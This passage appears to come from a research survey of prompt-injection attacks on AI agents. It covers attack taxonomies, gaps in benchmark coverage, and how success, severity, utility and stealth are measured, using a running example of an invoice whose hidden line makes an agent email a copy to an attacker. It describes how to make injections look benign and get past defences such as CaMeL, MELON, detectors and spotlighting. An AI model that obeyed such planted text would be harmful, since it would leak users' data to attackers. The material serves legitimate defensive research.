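### Dimensions that bear on looking benign

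Five dimensions affect whether some inspector would accept an attack as ordinary, although none records the inspector's verdict.

A person can judge the text only if it is visible. Interpretability affects what that person can make of it, but Chang and colleagues define it in two ways. In their overview, exposed text is interpretable if an average person could recognise it as an injection. In their full definition, it is interpretable if a reviewer could understand the requested behaviour without translation or decoding. The inconspicuous line easily meets the full definition but may not meet the one in the overview, since a bookkeeper can understand it without suspecting anything. The team's labels follow the full definition, so "directly interpretable" includes both blatant commands and lines that nobody would question.

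Topic relation matters to someone who compares the text with the user's request, because an on-topic instruction is harder to tell from legitimate content. Intended effect matters to someone who reads the log of tool calls. A content-only attack leaves the expected calls in the expected order, so checking tool names doesn't reveal it. Task completion matters to the user, who may look only at whether the job got done.

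Chang and colleagues point out that an attack that is both content-only and task preserving can pass the last two checks together. Some content-only attacks don't preserve the task. Changing the total in a summary, for example, makes the result incorrect. To qualify as both, an attack has to add or alter something that the user's task doesn't depend on, for example by adding an outsider's address to a correct answer as a support contact. Of the six documented attacks they classified, only the one that planted an instruction in Copilot's memory has both labels.

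### What nine benchmarks leave untested

Chang and colleagues applied the taxonomy to nine benchmarks. These were AgentDojo and other established tests, plus newer ones that focus on memory, split payloads or trusted sources. Most attacks in most benchmarks were visible, single-payload, directly interpretable, unconditional and not agent modifying. Attacks with the opposite values came mainly from benchmarks built to study them.

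A large benchmark can still be narrow. LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant, produced 208,095 distinct attack texts, but all of them belong to four scenarios with fixed goals.

The team then counted which pairs of values occurred together in at least one benchmark. Nine dimensions form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values:

$$\binom{9}{2} \times 2^2 = 144.$$

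Of the 144 combinations, 19 (13.2%) were not covered by any benchmark. Fifteen of the 19 pair two values listed second in the table above, which generally demand more of the attacker or the system. Each pair of dimensions has one such combination, for example hidden and conditional, so there are 36 in total. The untested share was therefore 41.7% for these combinations, compared with 4 of the other 108.

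In some ways, these figures make testing look more thorough than it is. A combination counts as covered even if it occurs only once, and a defence tested on one or two benchmarks has faced far fewer combinations than all nine provide. Covering every pair would also leave many sets of three or more values untested.

The unit of labelling also affects the count. Chang and colleagues labelled LLMail-Inject by its four scenarios, which hides differences in how contestants worded their attacks. They also treated interpretability somewhat separately, because anyone can encode an existing attack without redesigning the benchmark.

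### Automatic labels and why topic is difficult

Labelling thousands of attacks by hand would be slow, so the team built an automatic labeller. It used fixed rules to label fragmentation and interpretability, and a language model to label the other dimensions when the necessary information was available. It left out the source label because the benchmarks in this test included no trust policy. The researchers compared its results with their own labels on 1,049 instances: the 949 pairs from AgentDojo, 95 attacks from IPIArena (a benchmark based on a public attack competition) and 5 from Trojan Hippo, which tests attacks on memory.

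Of the four models tested, GPT-5.6-Luna was about as accurate as the more expensive GPT-5.6-Terra on most dimensions. It labelled the whole set for $0.91, compared with $25.95 for GPT-5.5. All four models matched the reference perfectly on fragmentation and interpretability because the fixed rules guaranteed it. The models differed most on topic relation and task completion, especially in the banking suite, where GPT-5.4-mini did noticeably worse than the three newer models.

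Topic relation is hard to label because it depends on how broadly someone describes the user's task. Booking a flight and booking a hotel are both travel, but Chang and colleagues treat them as different topics. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injection requests a separate transfer that reveals which music service the user subscribes to. GPT-5.6-Luna labelled the injection on-topic because both requests involve a payment, but the researchers had labelled it off-topic because the payments serve different purposes.

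The researchers' own labels raise the same difficulty. They classified the GitHub attack, in which a public issue led an agent to leak private repositories, as on-topic because the leak occurred within the GitHub workflow the user requested. Under their rules for the automatic labeller, however, a shared platform or mechanism does not make an attack on-topic, so a strict reading could make the leak off-topic.

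Labels for intended effect can depend just as much on the labeller's assumptions. When an injection instructed the agent to make the largest possible transfer instead of paying a bill, GPT-5.6-Luna identified only a changed recipient and amount. The reference label was tool-selection manipulation, perhaps because the agent would first have to look up the balance. In such cases, a measured "error" may be a disagreement about convention. Chang and colleagues suggest that application developers define topics more precisely for their own workflow, which would make labels more consistent within an application but harder to compare across applications.

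### The test on forty cases

To test whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's Workspace suite with one randomly chosen attack. GPT-5.6-Terra then rewrote each case to make the attack conditional, on-topic and content-only. The automatic labeller accepted 35 of the rewritten cases on the first attempt and the other five within three attempts.

GPT-5.6-Luna resisted all 40 original attacks, with or without an added defence, and completed every user task without the defence. Seven of the 40 variants (17.5%) succeeded against the undefended agent. The team repeated the test with the older Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives counts out of 40 variants.

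| Added defence | What it does | Luna: attacks that succeeded | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Llama: user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7 | 10 | 14 |
| CaMeL | keeps outside data away from planning and applies policies to tool calls | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| MELON | compares the agent's behaviour with its behaviour on a masked task | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| DeBERTa detector | classifies incoming text | 3 | 5 | 9 |
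| PromptArmor | uses a language model to find and remove injections | 3 | 2 | 14 |

With Luna, these counts are attack success rates of 2.5% for CaMeL, 20% for MELON and 7.5% for both DeBERTa and PromptArmor. Although DeBERTa and PromptArmor had the same attack success rate, Luna completed 90% of the user tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa. It completed 27.5% with CaMeL. Successful attacks on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which the team tested as a separate model, also rose from zero to seven.

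Each case accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so MELON and no defence differ by only one case, too few to show which is safer. MELON's result may reflect the weakness of disguised-task tests described earlier, since every variant was conditional.

Like the earlier results on AgentDojo's stock attacks, the experiment shows that an agent's resistance to those attacks proves little about its resistance to others. It can't show which of the three properties caused the change, because the generator could edit the user's task as well as the attack, and the goals and success criteria could differ between the two sets. Chang and colleagues therefore call the shifts descriptive. It may simply be easier to make an agent alter an answer than to make it email a user's files to a stranger. Gong and colleagues' tests of near-correct attacks also suggest this.

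The results also don't show whether the variants would look more ordinary to a person. The acceptance check covered their taxonomy labels, none of which indicates whether a reader would be suspicious.

### PIAtlas and the wording of attacks

Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks in their taxonomy, PIAtlas, by how the attacker constructed the text to make a model comply. They leave out how the text arrived, what the attacker wanted and how the attacker found the wording. They start from a simplified account of six decisions that a model makes before acting on an instruction. Each decision depends on one part of the text, which an attacker can change without changing the request. The six decisions give six classes, which divide into 34 techniques and 131 more specific forms.

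PIAtlas labels apply to stretches of text, so one attack can have several labels. Damianakis and Psounis used the labels to compare 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, where contestants could revise their attacks against working defences. The table gives the percentage of templates that contain each class.

| Class | What the attacker changes | Thirteen benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
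|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | the apparent source | 35 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | how legible the text is to inspection | 5 | 69 |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | 29 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | the situation or the model's role | 14 | 4 |
| Output coercion | the form of the response | 8 | 12 |

Contestants who faced defences relied much more on false sources, disguised wording and persuasion than the benchmarks do. The table gives shares of attempts, and only about 2% of the competition's distinct submissions succeeded, so it doesn't show which class works best. The use of obfuscation also doesn't measure how benign an input looks, because encoded text may get past a filter and still look very odd to a bookkeeper.

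Taxonomies differ in how they classify instructions that a person can't see. PIAtlas puts an instruction in a web page's comments outside its classes, because the comment affects only how the page is displayed. It classifies an instruction in invisible characters as obfuscation, because the model itself receives altered characters. Chang and colleagues label both as hidden.

The labels seem fairly reliable. A language model assigned them and had to quote the words that supported each one. The first author also labelled 300 records independently, and the model's labels matched these with a micro-F1 of 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Micro-F1 penalises both missed and mistaken labels, and a perfect match scores 1. Only one person labelled the records, so the test doesn't measure whether two people would agree.

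Damianakis and Psounis also compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes. Of the 1,488 categories in those schemes, 779 matched at least one of the six classes, the other 709 described something other than construction, and none required a seventh class. This supports the six classes, but the test is not very demanding because instruction manipulation applies by default to any injection that fits nowhere else, so few attacks could fall outside the scheme. Damianakis and Psounis would add a class only if it had a mechanism that no existing class can express, at least three independent sources and a defence of its own.

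### Other ways to divide the field

Literature surveys often build taxonomies by classifying papers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 78 papers up to October 2025, 37 of them about attacks, and sorts the attack papers by how the attacker produced the text. In 23, the attacks came from manual templates, a language model or special encodings. In the other 14, an algorithm searched for effective wording. This division helps estimate the resources an attacker needs, but someone inspecting a document can't apply it, because the same line in an invoice would belong to one group if a person wrote it and to the other if a search produced it.

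That survey records visibility in a separate column and marks 27 of the 37 attack papers as "invisible". The attack is an optimised string with no ordinary meaning in 11 of these papers, buried in a large context in 10, encoded in 3, and imperceptible in visual material in 3. A human reader would notice a meaningless string at once, even though it may escape a filter that searches for known phrases, so 27 can't be used as a count of benign-looking attacks.

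Truong-Le and colleagues classify attacks by the decisive cause of the compromise. Malicious instructions in a web page, an email and a document count as one attack if they exploit the same confusion between instructions and data. One file can contain two attacks if one depends on the agent following text and the other on the computer running code. The largest of their eight classes, manipulation of tools and their descriptions, has 70 attacks. Ordinary prompt injection has 57, and manipulation of goals and plans, which includes harm spread over seemingly valid steps, has 11. These counts depend on which attacks researchers have written about and how finely the team divided them, not on how often attacks occur.

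When each attack can belong to only one class, some findings can also follow from how the classes are defined. All 19 backdoor attacks in the collection activate when a trigger appears, and all 18 multi-agent attacks spread from one agent to another. Truong-Le and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns partly reflect their class definitions.

Cryptography offers a more formal approach, in which an attack is a game. The definition lists the attacker's powers, such as seeing the model's internals, sending it queries, adding to its training data or adding to the context it reads. The attacker wins if the request, context and result together break a stated rule:

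$$\varphi(\text{request}, \text{context}, \text{result}) = 0.$$

In the invoice example, the attacker can only add to the context and wins if the agent emails the copy. The game makes the threat model exact, but nobody can write $\varphi$ as a program for open-ended work, because the program would have to define what counts as a correct, useful and harmless answer. Like the earlier formula for prompt injection, the game also sets no condition on how the added text looks.

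The network company Cisco introduced its taxonomy in the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which described earlier frameworks as covering only parts of the field. The report separated jailbreaking from prompt injection, which it classed as goal hijacking. Nine months later, Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* merged the two under goal hijacking because researchers could not reliably tell the hardest cases apart and detectors had to learn from inconsistent labels. Lower-level categories still record where the input came from. Cisco also wrote a detailed specification for each category, with examples that fall inside and outside it, for a language model to apply.

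Damianakis and Psounis keep the two terms separate, while Cisco merges them. Either choice can be right, depending on the purpose. A filter may only need to block the input, but an investigator needs to know whether the user was the attacker or the victim. Cisco gives no figures to show that merging the terms improved detection.

### One invoice under five schemes

The table applies five of these schemes to both versions of the invoice. The labels are inferred from the published definitions.

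| Scheme | Inconspicuous line | Blatant line |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | nine labels, including task preserving | the same, but task disrupting |
| Damianakis and Psounis | instruction manipulation, by indirect phrasing | instruction manipulation, by override and plain command |
| Wang, Li and colleagues' survey | manual template, if a person wrote it | manual template, if a person wrote it |
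| Truong-Le and colleagues | prompt injection and action hijacking | prompt injection and action hijacking |
| Cisco | goal hijacking, if someone finds the line | goal hijacking |

Only PIAtlas separates the two versions by their wording, and it treats them as different techniques within the same class. A study that reported results by class would therefore group them together.

Investigators using Cisco's scheme can misclassify attacks that rely on inconspicuous text. The scheme's new category of goal drift covers an agent that pursues a different objective without an identifiable external instruction. Suppose an agent emails a supplier's invoice to a stranger because of an instruction worded as a payment term. An investigator who mistakes that instruction for ordinary business language could record the incident as goal drift. The company might then tighten the agent's permissions without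 warning anyone about the supplier's invoices.

The schemes differ more if the attacker changes the invoice so that the agent saves the mailbox rule to its memory and follows it next month. Chang and colleagues would change one label, from non agent modifying to agent modifying. Truong-Le and colleagues would probably move the attack from prompt injection to memory poisoning, because it now depends on the stored rule. The class in PIAtlas need not change, because memory is only another route for the text to reach the model.

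## What counts as a successful attack

A taxonomy label describes what the attacker meant an attack to do, but an attempt can stop well short of that. Most studies report an attack success rate (ASR), but they count success at different points between an agent reading the hostile text and someone suffering a loss. The same hundred runs can give a rate of 90% or 12%, depending on the point used.

### One hundred altered invoices

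Suppose an attacker sends the inconspicuous version of the invoice to 100 companies, and at each one a user asks an agent to summarize it. The counts below are hypothetical.

| Checkpoint | What has happened | Attempts | Share of all 100 | Share of the 90 that read the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content retrieved | the added line enters the agent's context | 90 | 90% | 100% |
| Content stored | the agent saves the mailbox rule to its memory | 20 | 20% | 22.2% |
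| Text changed | the agent writes that it should send a copy | 60 | 60% | 66.7% |
| Tool selected | the model issues a call to email the outside mailbox | 45 | 45% | 50.0% |
| Tool call executed | the runtime carries out the call | 30 | 30% | 33.3% |
| Outside state changed | a copy arrives in the mailbox | 24 | 24% | 26.7% |
| Harm done | the copy contains something the attacker can use | 12 | 12% | 13.3% |

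Ten agents read only the first page, so they never reach the payment terms. In 15 cases the model calls the email tool, but the user refuses the call or a company rule blocks it. Six messages bounce, and half of the delivered copies are worthless to the attacker. An agent can also save the rule for next month without sending anything today, so storage is a separate branch of this sequence.

The success rate depends on the denominator as well as the checkpoint. The 24 delivered copies are 24% of all attempts, 26.7% of the attempts in which the agent read the line, and 80% of the executed calls. An attacker would care about the first figure, someone comparing models about the second, and a mail administrator about the third.

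Attacks on memory often combine several denominators. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) computes an end-to-end rate as

$$\mathrm{E2E} = \mathrm{IR} \times \mathrm{RR} \times \mathrm{UR}.$$

The injection rate (IR) is the share of all samples in which the agent stores the hostile text. The retrieval rate (RR) is the share of those samples in which the agent later retrieves the text, and the usage rate (UR) is the share of retrieved cases in which the agent uses it. If 20 of the 100 agents store the mailbox rule, 15 of those 20 retrieve it next month, and 9 of those 15 send a copy, the usage rate is 60% but the end-to-end rate is 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.60, or 9%.

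*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) isolates the later phase of some attacks by putting the poisoned content in the agent's files before the session starts. This is a sound way to study how an agent treats stored text, but the resulting success rate doesn't reflect how hard it is to get the text stored.

#### Attempts that never reach the agent

A low attack success rate (ASR) can also mean that the agent never encountered the attack. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed injections at different turns of a five-turn task. The ASR against GPT-4o-mini fell from 60% at the first turn to 0% at the fifth. Some agents finish before the later turns, so the study separates runs in which the agent read the injection and ignored it from runs in which the agent never reached it. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) reports an exposure rate alongside ASR and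 labels a run inconclusive if the agent neither encountered the attack nor warned the user about one.

Faulty test software can keep injections from reaching the model without anyone noticing. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a test suite that inserted an injection only when a description field matched one of four fixed phrases. The suite never delivered 39 of its 43 injections but still counted them as trials. One open model had a previously reported attack success rate (ASR) of 62.8%, but in Shaw's corrected version it read the injected text in 41 of 43 cases and followed it in none. The missing injections should have lowered the earlier figure, but a second fault, in how the suite recognised success, had raised it.

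An agent can also do what an attacker wants without being attacked. In *LongPIBench* (2026), DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat met the attacker's goal in 2% of email summaries with no injection present, compared with 36% under the simplest attack. That baseline is small, but it would matter more for an attack meant to make an agent produce a wrong total, since agents get some totals wrong without being attacked.

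### The rates that share a name

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on threats to agents. Of these, 66 reported attack success rate (ASR) or an equivalent score as their main result. Only 19 of the 66 also reported how well the agent did the user's work under the same attack.

The survey lists several quantities with this name or a similar one. An injection success rate counts malicious records that enter the agent's memory, whether or not the agent acts on them. An ensemble rate counts a success if any of several versions of a prompt works, so it depends on how many versions the attacker tries. Retrieval, intermediate and end-to-end rates measure success at different points in the agent's work. In the invoice example, an injection rate would be 20%, a rate measured when the model selects the email tool would be 45%, and an end-to-end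 rate would be 24% if the attacker's goal is to get a copy into the mailbox.

An attack's intermediate success rate can be much higher than its end-to-end rate. AgentPoison, an attack on agents' memories, has a retrieval rate of 81.2% and an end-to-end rate of 62.6%. In WASP, a test environment for web agents, the intermediate rate reaches 85.7% and the end-to-end rate 16.7%. WASP's developers call this "security by incompetence" because the agents began the attacker's task but failed to finish it. This protection may not last as agents improve.

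*ANGLER* (2026), a more recent test of web agents, shows a similar gap. Agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases and completed the attacker's objective in 17.1%. For two current models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, engagement was at most 5.4% for pop-ups and other attacks that worked through the web page, but direct prompt injection still succeeded in 32.5% and 32.9% of cases.

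Two studies can report the same success rate without being comparable. In their survey, Shahriar and colleagues found two that both reported an average of exactly 84.30%, but one averaged over 13 models and the other over three application areas, and they counted different events as successes. Shahriar and colleagues propose that every study state its denominator and its condition for success, and report the end-to-end success rate alongside any rate measured at an earlier stage. They also ask for a utility figure under the same attack and the tokens and time the attack uses.

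#### Three levels of compromise

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) groups attack outcomes into three levels. *Model compromise* means that hostile content changes the model's response. *Agent compromise* means that the attack changes the agent's goal, state, plan or selected action. *System impact* means a verifiable change outside the model that is unauthorised, harmful or persistent. In the invoice example, the counts would be 60, 45 and 24.

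The scheme is easy to report and keeps researchers from presenting a worrying sentence as a completed theft, but the boundaries between its measures still need work. For example, saving the mailbox rule could count as agent compromise because it changes the agent's own state, or as system impact because the change persists. Baek and colleagues leave open how to define and validate the three measures across different tasks.

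### How evaluators detect success

Two studies can use the same checkpoint but differ on which runs count as reaching it. Automatic checks look for a fixed string, a tool call or a change in the environment, while a language-model judge reads the reply or the log. The table lists errors that each method could make on the invoice, inferred by reasoning rather than measured.

| Check | What it examines | Possible false success | Possible missed success |
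|---|---|---|---|
| String match | the attacker's address in the agent's output | the reply quotes the address in a warning | the agent writes the address in another form |
| Tool name | use of the email tool | the user had asked for an email | the agent leaks the file through another tool |
| Tool call with arguments | an email call to that address | a later control blocks the call | the agent leaks the file through another tool |
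| Environment state | a copy in the mailbox | the copy was due to go there anyway | the leak is in a place the check ignores |
| Language-model judge | the reply or the log | the judge mistakes a legitimate email for a leak | the judge overlooks a step or obeys the injection |

Shaw compared the second and third checks on the same 258 recorded runs. Matching only the tool's name gave an ASR of 21.7%, while matching the arguments too gave 1.2%. The name-only check misclassified 53 runs because the user's task often needed the same tool that the attacker wanted. An agent that queried a database exactly as its user asked could therefore count as compromised.

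Checking the environment avoids that mistake, but the check can be too narrow. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested a defence that removed dangerous tools, including email, from GPT-4o mini's toolkit in AgentDojo. The benchmark's ASR fell from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 defended runs, the agent sent the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. AgentDojo checked for an email, so it recorded the run as a successful defence.

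A language-model judge can recognise an unexpected route like this one, but it makes other errors. Shahriar and colleagues cite an automated judge for computer-use agents whose F1 scores against human labels were 0.76 and 0.79, where 1 is perfect. They add that the developers of a later benchmark say injections can mislead this judge, which is the risk AgentDojo's designers wanted to avoid. Such errors would increase as attacks improve, when an accurate count matters most.

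Some attack outcomes are matters of degree, so counting successes requires a threshold. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) sets a different one for each attack goal. An attack meant to waste resources, for example, succeeds if a run uses more than five times the tokens or time of a benign run. For leaks, *From Monoliths to Swarms* reports a strict rate that counts only full leaks and an inclusive rate that also counts partial ones. The attack success rate (ASR) therefore depends on the chosen threshold as well as on how the agents behave.

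### Refusal by the model or interception by the software

An attack can fail because the model declined to follow it or because the surrounding software stopped the action. ASR does not distinguish these cases, but a company that wants to improve its defences needs to know which happened. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, separates them with a method called GDA Measurement. A gateway records everything that passes between the agent's software and the model. A judging agent then reads this record together with the attack conversation and assigns the run to one of four classes. It judges each run twice. If the two verdicts differ or the judge cannot reach one, a person decides.

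Han applied the method to 900 runs in which a hostile agent, with valid credentials, sent tasks to a target agent.

| Class | Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the model does not carry out the malicious part | 451 | 50.11% |
| B | the model begins it and stops of its own accord | 124 | 13.78% |
| C | the model goes along with it fully, but the agent's software blocks it | 82 | 9.11% |
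| D | the attack achieves its objective | 243 | 27.00% |

The semantic refusal rate is the share of class A. The semantic breach rate is the combined share of the other three classes, here 49.89%. The interception rate is the share of class C. The penetration rate is the share of class D, and is the usual attack success rate (ASR).

The interception rate of 9.11% can be misleading because its denominator includes the many runs in which the software had nothing to intercept. The model complied fully in 325 runs (classes C and D), and the software stopped 82 of them, so it intercepted 25.2% of the attacks that reached it.

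The four classes also change how three agent programs compare. The penetration rate was 12% for Hermes, 24% for OpenClaw and 45% for Claude Code. OpenClaw had a lower rate than Claude Code even though models running in it refused fewer attacks, 35% compared with 46%. Its rate was lower because 41% of its runs ended in class B or C, compared with 9% for Claude Code.

These labels show where an attack stopped, but not always why. Hermes had the highest refusal rate, 69.33%. Although the model made these refusals, Han attributes the high rate to a warning that the Hermes software adds to incoming messages, stating that the sender is untrusted. Class A also includes runs in which the model did only the harmless part of a task, so a Class A label doesn't show that the model recognised an attack. Han designed the attacks to produce a mixture of outcomes, so the shares demonstrate the method and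 don't estimate the risk to deployed agents.

An attack with a low penetration rate can still do damage that the rate doesn't count. In *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), Han planted a malicious tool in an agent's toolkit and used a label to tell the model to inspect a tool's code before using it. When the user's task required the malicious tool, the label cut the penetration rate sharply, but 76.1% of runs still showed what Han calls local leakage.

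### How much harm a success does

Owiredu-Ashley's severity scale grades a run by the worst action the agent took for the attacker. The grade depends on whether anyone can reverse the action, whether its effects reach another party, and whether it gives someone new access.

| Level | Worst outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | no harmful action | the agent only summarises the invoice |
| L1 | a control blocked the attempt | the runtime rejects the email call |
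| L2 | reversible, affects only the user | the agent creates an unwanted draft |
| L3 | irreversible, affects only the user | the agent deletes the invoice for good |
| L4 | reaches another party or shared state | the agent emails a copy to the attacker |
| L5 | gives someone new access or privileges | the agent shares the invoice folder with the attacker |
| L6 | several harmful actions of increasing severity | the agent emails a copy, then escalates further |

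A program assigns the levels by comparing the agent's tool calls with the attacker's goal, without using the benchmark's success check. The two measures disagreed on more than the single calendar invitation. With no defence, GPT-4o mini took an action graded L3 or above in 35 of 50 runs (70%), while AgentDojo's ASR for the same runs was 48%. The gap is probably partly because some injected tasks had two steps, such as sending data out and then deleting the record, and the benchmark would not count an attack as successful if the agent did only the first. The grading program may also attribute too many of the agent's actions to the attacker.

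Spotlighting, a defence that marks retrieved text as data, lowered the model's ASR from 48% to 40%, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Owiredu-Ashley concludes that the episodes the defence failed to stop became more dangerous, but a difference of two runs in 50 could easily be chance. The case does show that ASR and severity can move in opposite directions.

Three language-model judges also graded 188 of the runs from plain descriptions. They agreed closely (alpha of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement), but all three graded every L6 sequence as L4 because they detected the outgoing message and missed the escalation after it. High agreement between judges therefore doesn't prove that their grades are correct.

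The levels rank actions by kind, regardless of how much harm they do, so emailing an outsider a worthless receipt is L4, while irreversibly deleting a year of the user's own records is L3. The scale also covers only tools that change something. If an injection makes the agent report the wrong amount due, the run gets L0, even if the user then pays that amount.

#### Loss compared with a clean memory

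Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, measure harm by what happens to the agent's later work. They give the agent an altered memory in one run and a clean one in a matched run. Each task has $m$ requirements, and $c_j$ records how far the agent satisfied requirement $j$, from 0 to 1. The loss $L$ is the average shortfall, and counterfactual memory regret (CMR) is the expected extra loss from the alteration:

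$$L = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} c_j, \qquad \mathrm{CMR} = \mathbb{E}\big[L^{\text{edit}} - L^{\text{clean}}\big].$$

Suppose each of two false memories spoils 30 of 100 tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed perfectly, and has no effect on the rest. Both have an ASR of 30%. If the first makes the agent miss one of four requirements in each spoiled task, its CMR is 0.30 × 0.25, or 0.075. If the second makes it miss all four, its CMR is 0.30.

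The difference matters when an attacker can choose between alterations. From one fixed set, Zou and colleagues selected some alterations for their success rate and others for the loss they caused. Selecting for success raised ASR by 17.8 percentage points over a random choice but added only 0.013 to the loss. Selecting for loss added 0.100 and kept ASR high. Testers who search only for the most successful attack can therefore overlook the most damaging one. The search relied on feedback that a real attacker might not have, from copies of the agent working on tasks like those in the final test.

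CMR and the action scale miss nearly opposite kinds of harm. In AgentDojo, CMR's requirements come from the user's task, so secretly emailing a copy of the invoice adds nothing to the loss if the summary is correct and no requirement forbids extra emails. A wrong total does increase the loss. Neither measure covers the harm in both cases, and neither quantifies it.

### Utility under attack

An attack that ruins the summary is easier to notice than one that leaves it intact, so studies also report utility under attack. The formulas differ in more ways than the one that separates AgentDojo from *SecOPD*. Suppose the hundred invoice runs divide as follows, again with 24 delivered copies.

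| | Copy delivered | No copy delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Summary correct | 20 | 60 |
| Summary wrong or missing | 4 | 16 |

AgentDojo's original rule leaves out the 20 correct summaries that came with a leak and gives 60%, while *SecOPD*'s includes them and gives 80%.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, trained a small model by reinforcement learning to write injections, with up to 260 attempts on each pair of user task and injected task. Their rule gives each pair a single score for utility:

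1. If any attempt achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's task, the score is 1.
2. If some attempt achieves the attacker's goal but none achieves both, the score is 0.
3. If no attempt achieves the attacker's goal but the agent completes the user's task, the score is 1.
4. In every other case the score is 0.

With one attempt per pair, the four-case rule also gives 80% for the table above, but it differs from the other rules when there are several attempts. For example, an agent might make three attempts on one invoice. It fails at everything in the first attempt and writes a correct summary in the second and third, but sends the copy only in the third. Average utility over the three attempts is one third under AgentDojo's rule and two thirds under *SecOPD*'s, while the four-case rule gives 1.

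This may help explain why utility in the study sometimes rises under attack. GPT-5-nano completed 80.41% of user tasks with no attack and scored 90.20% with the learned injections, while AgentDojo's fixed attacks lowered its utility to 67–70%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility on the banking suite rose from 75.00% to 98.52%. The paper attributes the rise to training, which rewarded injections that left the user's task intact. That is plausible, but repeated tries also give an unreliable agent more chances to get a task right, and the rule can keep the best result. When the team reused finished injections on new tasks and averaged the scores, GPT-4o-mini's utility fell from 75.0% to 37.5%. The tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

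Shaw's formula is also more lenient because it counts a run as useful if the agent called every tool the user's task requires. An agent that opened the invoice and then reported the wrong total would pass.

The choice of tasks affects utility under any of these formulas. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of prompt injection, point out that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. A defence that discards every instruction in retrieved text loses little utility on such tasks. An agent with this defence could summarise an invoice well, but it might fail if the user asked it to pay the invoice by following the steps printed on it.

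## Measuring how benign the input looked and whether the user noticed

Success rates and utility scores don't measure whether anyone could have noticed the attack. Researchers use "stealth" both for inputs that look benign and for attacks that the agent's final reply doesn't reveal. In the altered invoice example, either can occur without the other. In all four cases below, the agent has emailed a copy to the attacker's mailbox.

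| | Reply mentions the email | Reply contains only the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Inconspicuous line | a bookkeeper accepts the invoice, but the user can learn from the reply that a copy went out | neither the invoice nor the reply looks wrong |
| Blatant line | both the invoice and the reply look wrong | anyone who opens the invoice sees the order, but the reply looks normal |

The bottom-right case is realistic because people often ask for a summary to avoid opening the document. That attack would count as stealthy in a study that measures only replies, but not in one that measures only inputs.

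### Automatic scores for the input

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A meaningless string that an algorithm found by trial and error scores very high, so a perplexity filter can catch it. Both versions of the invoice line are grammatical English, however, and would probably score low.

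The score also rises for harmless text, such as the account numbers and part codes in genuine invoices, which no model can predict. Averaging over a long document can also hide a short stretch of nonsense. If 980 tokens of an invoice have a perplexity of 10 and 20 tokens of nonsense have a perplexity of 10,000, the whole document scores about 11.5, barely more than a clean one. Scoring short passages separately would expose the nonsense, but it would also flag the genuine part codes.

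Keyword scores count phrases that often appear in known attacks. They catch a stock command to ignore earlier instructions but miss the same command in different words. Length is an even weaker sign of an attack, since an attack can be as short as one changed account number. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian matched the attack and benign emails in their test for vocabulary and length so that neither score would help tell them apart.

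Wang (2026), in *AttackEval*, combines length and keywords in one stealth score. On the most plausible reading of the formula, it is

$$\mathrm{Stealth}(p) = 0.5 \cdot \min\!\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(p)}{20},\, 1\Big) + 0.5 \cdot \big(1 - \mathrm{kw\_density}(p)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{len}(p)$ is the length of the attack text and $\mathrm{kw\_density}(p)$ is the density of obvious injection keywords in it. The formula rewards a text for being long, up to a limit of 20 units, and for avoiding the listed words. It has no term for grammar, for the surrounding document or for what a reader would think.

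The score can rank the blatant version of the invoice line above the inconspicuous one. Suppose that it measures length in words, that the blatant line has 25 words, including two keywords, and that the inconspicuous line has 12 words and no keywords. The blatant line then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.96, and the inconspicuous line scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.80. If the score measures length in characters instead, both lines reach the length limit and score 0.96 and 1.00, so the order is correct but the difference is small.

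Wang reports that the score correlates with attack success, weakly against a keyword filter ($r \approx 0.21$) and strongly against the most elaborate of three filters ($r \approx 0.71$). In that study, an attack succeeded if its text got past the filter. The victim was a rule-based simulation, so the study did not test whether a language model would obey the text. Both the score and the filters are based on surface features of the wording, which may account for some of the correlation.

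One result also looks inconsistent. Encoded attacks passed the second filter in 72% of cases and the third in 76%, even though each filter is supposed to add checks to the one before. With 25 texts per category, the difference is one text.

### Ratings by classifiers and language models

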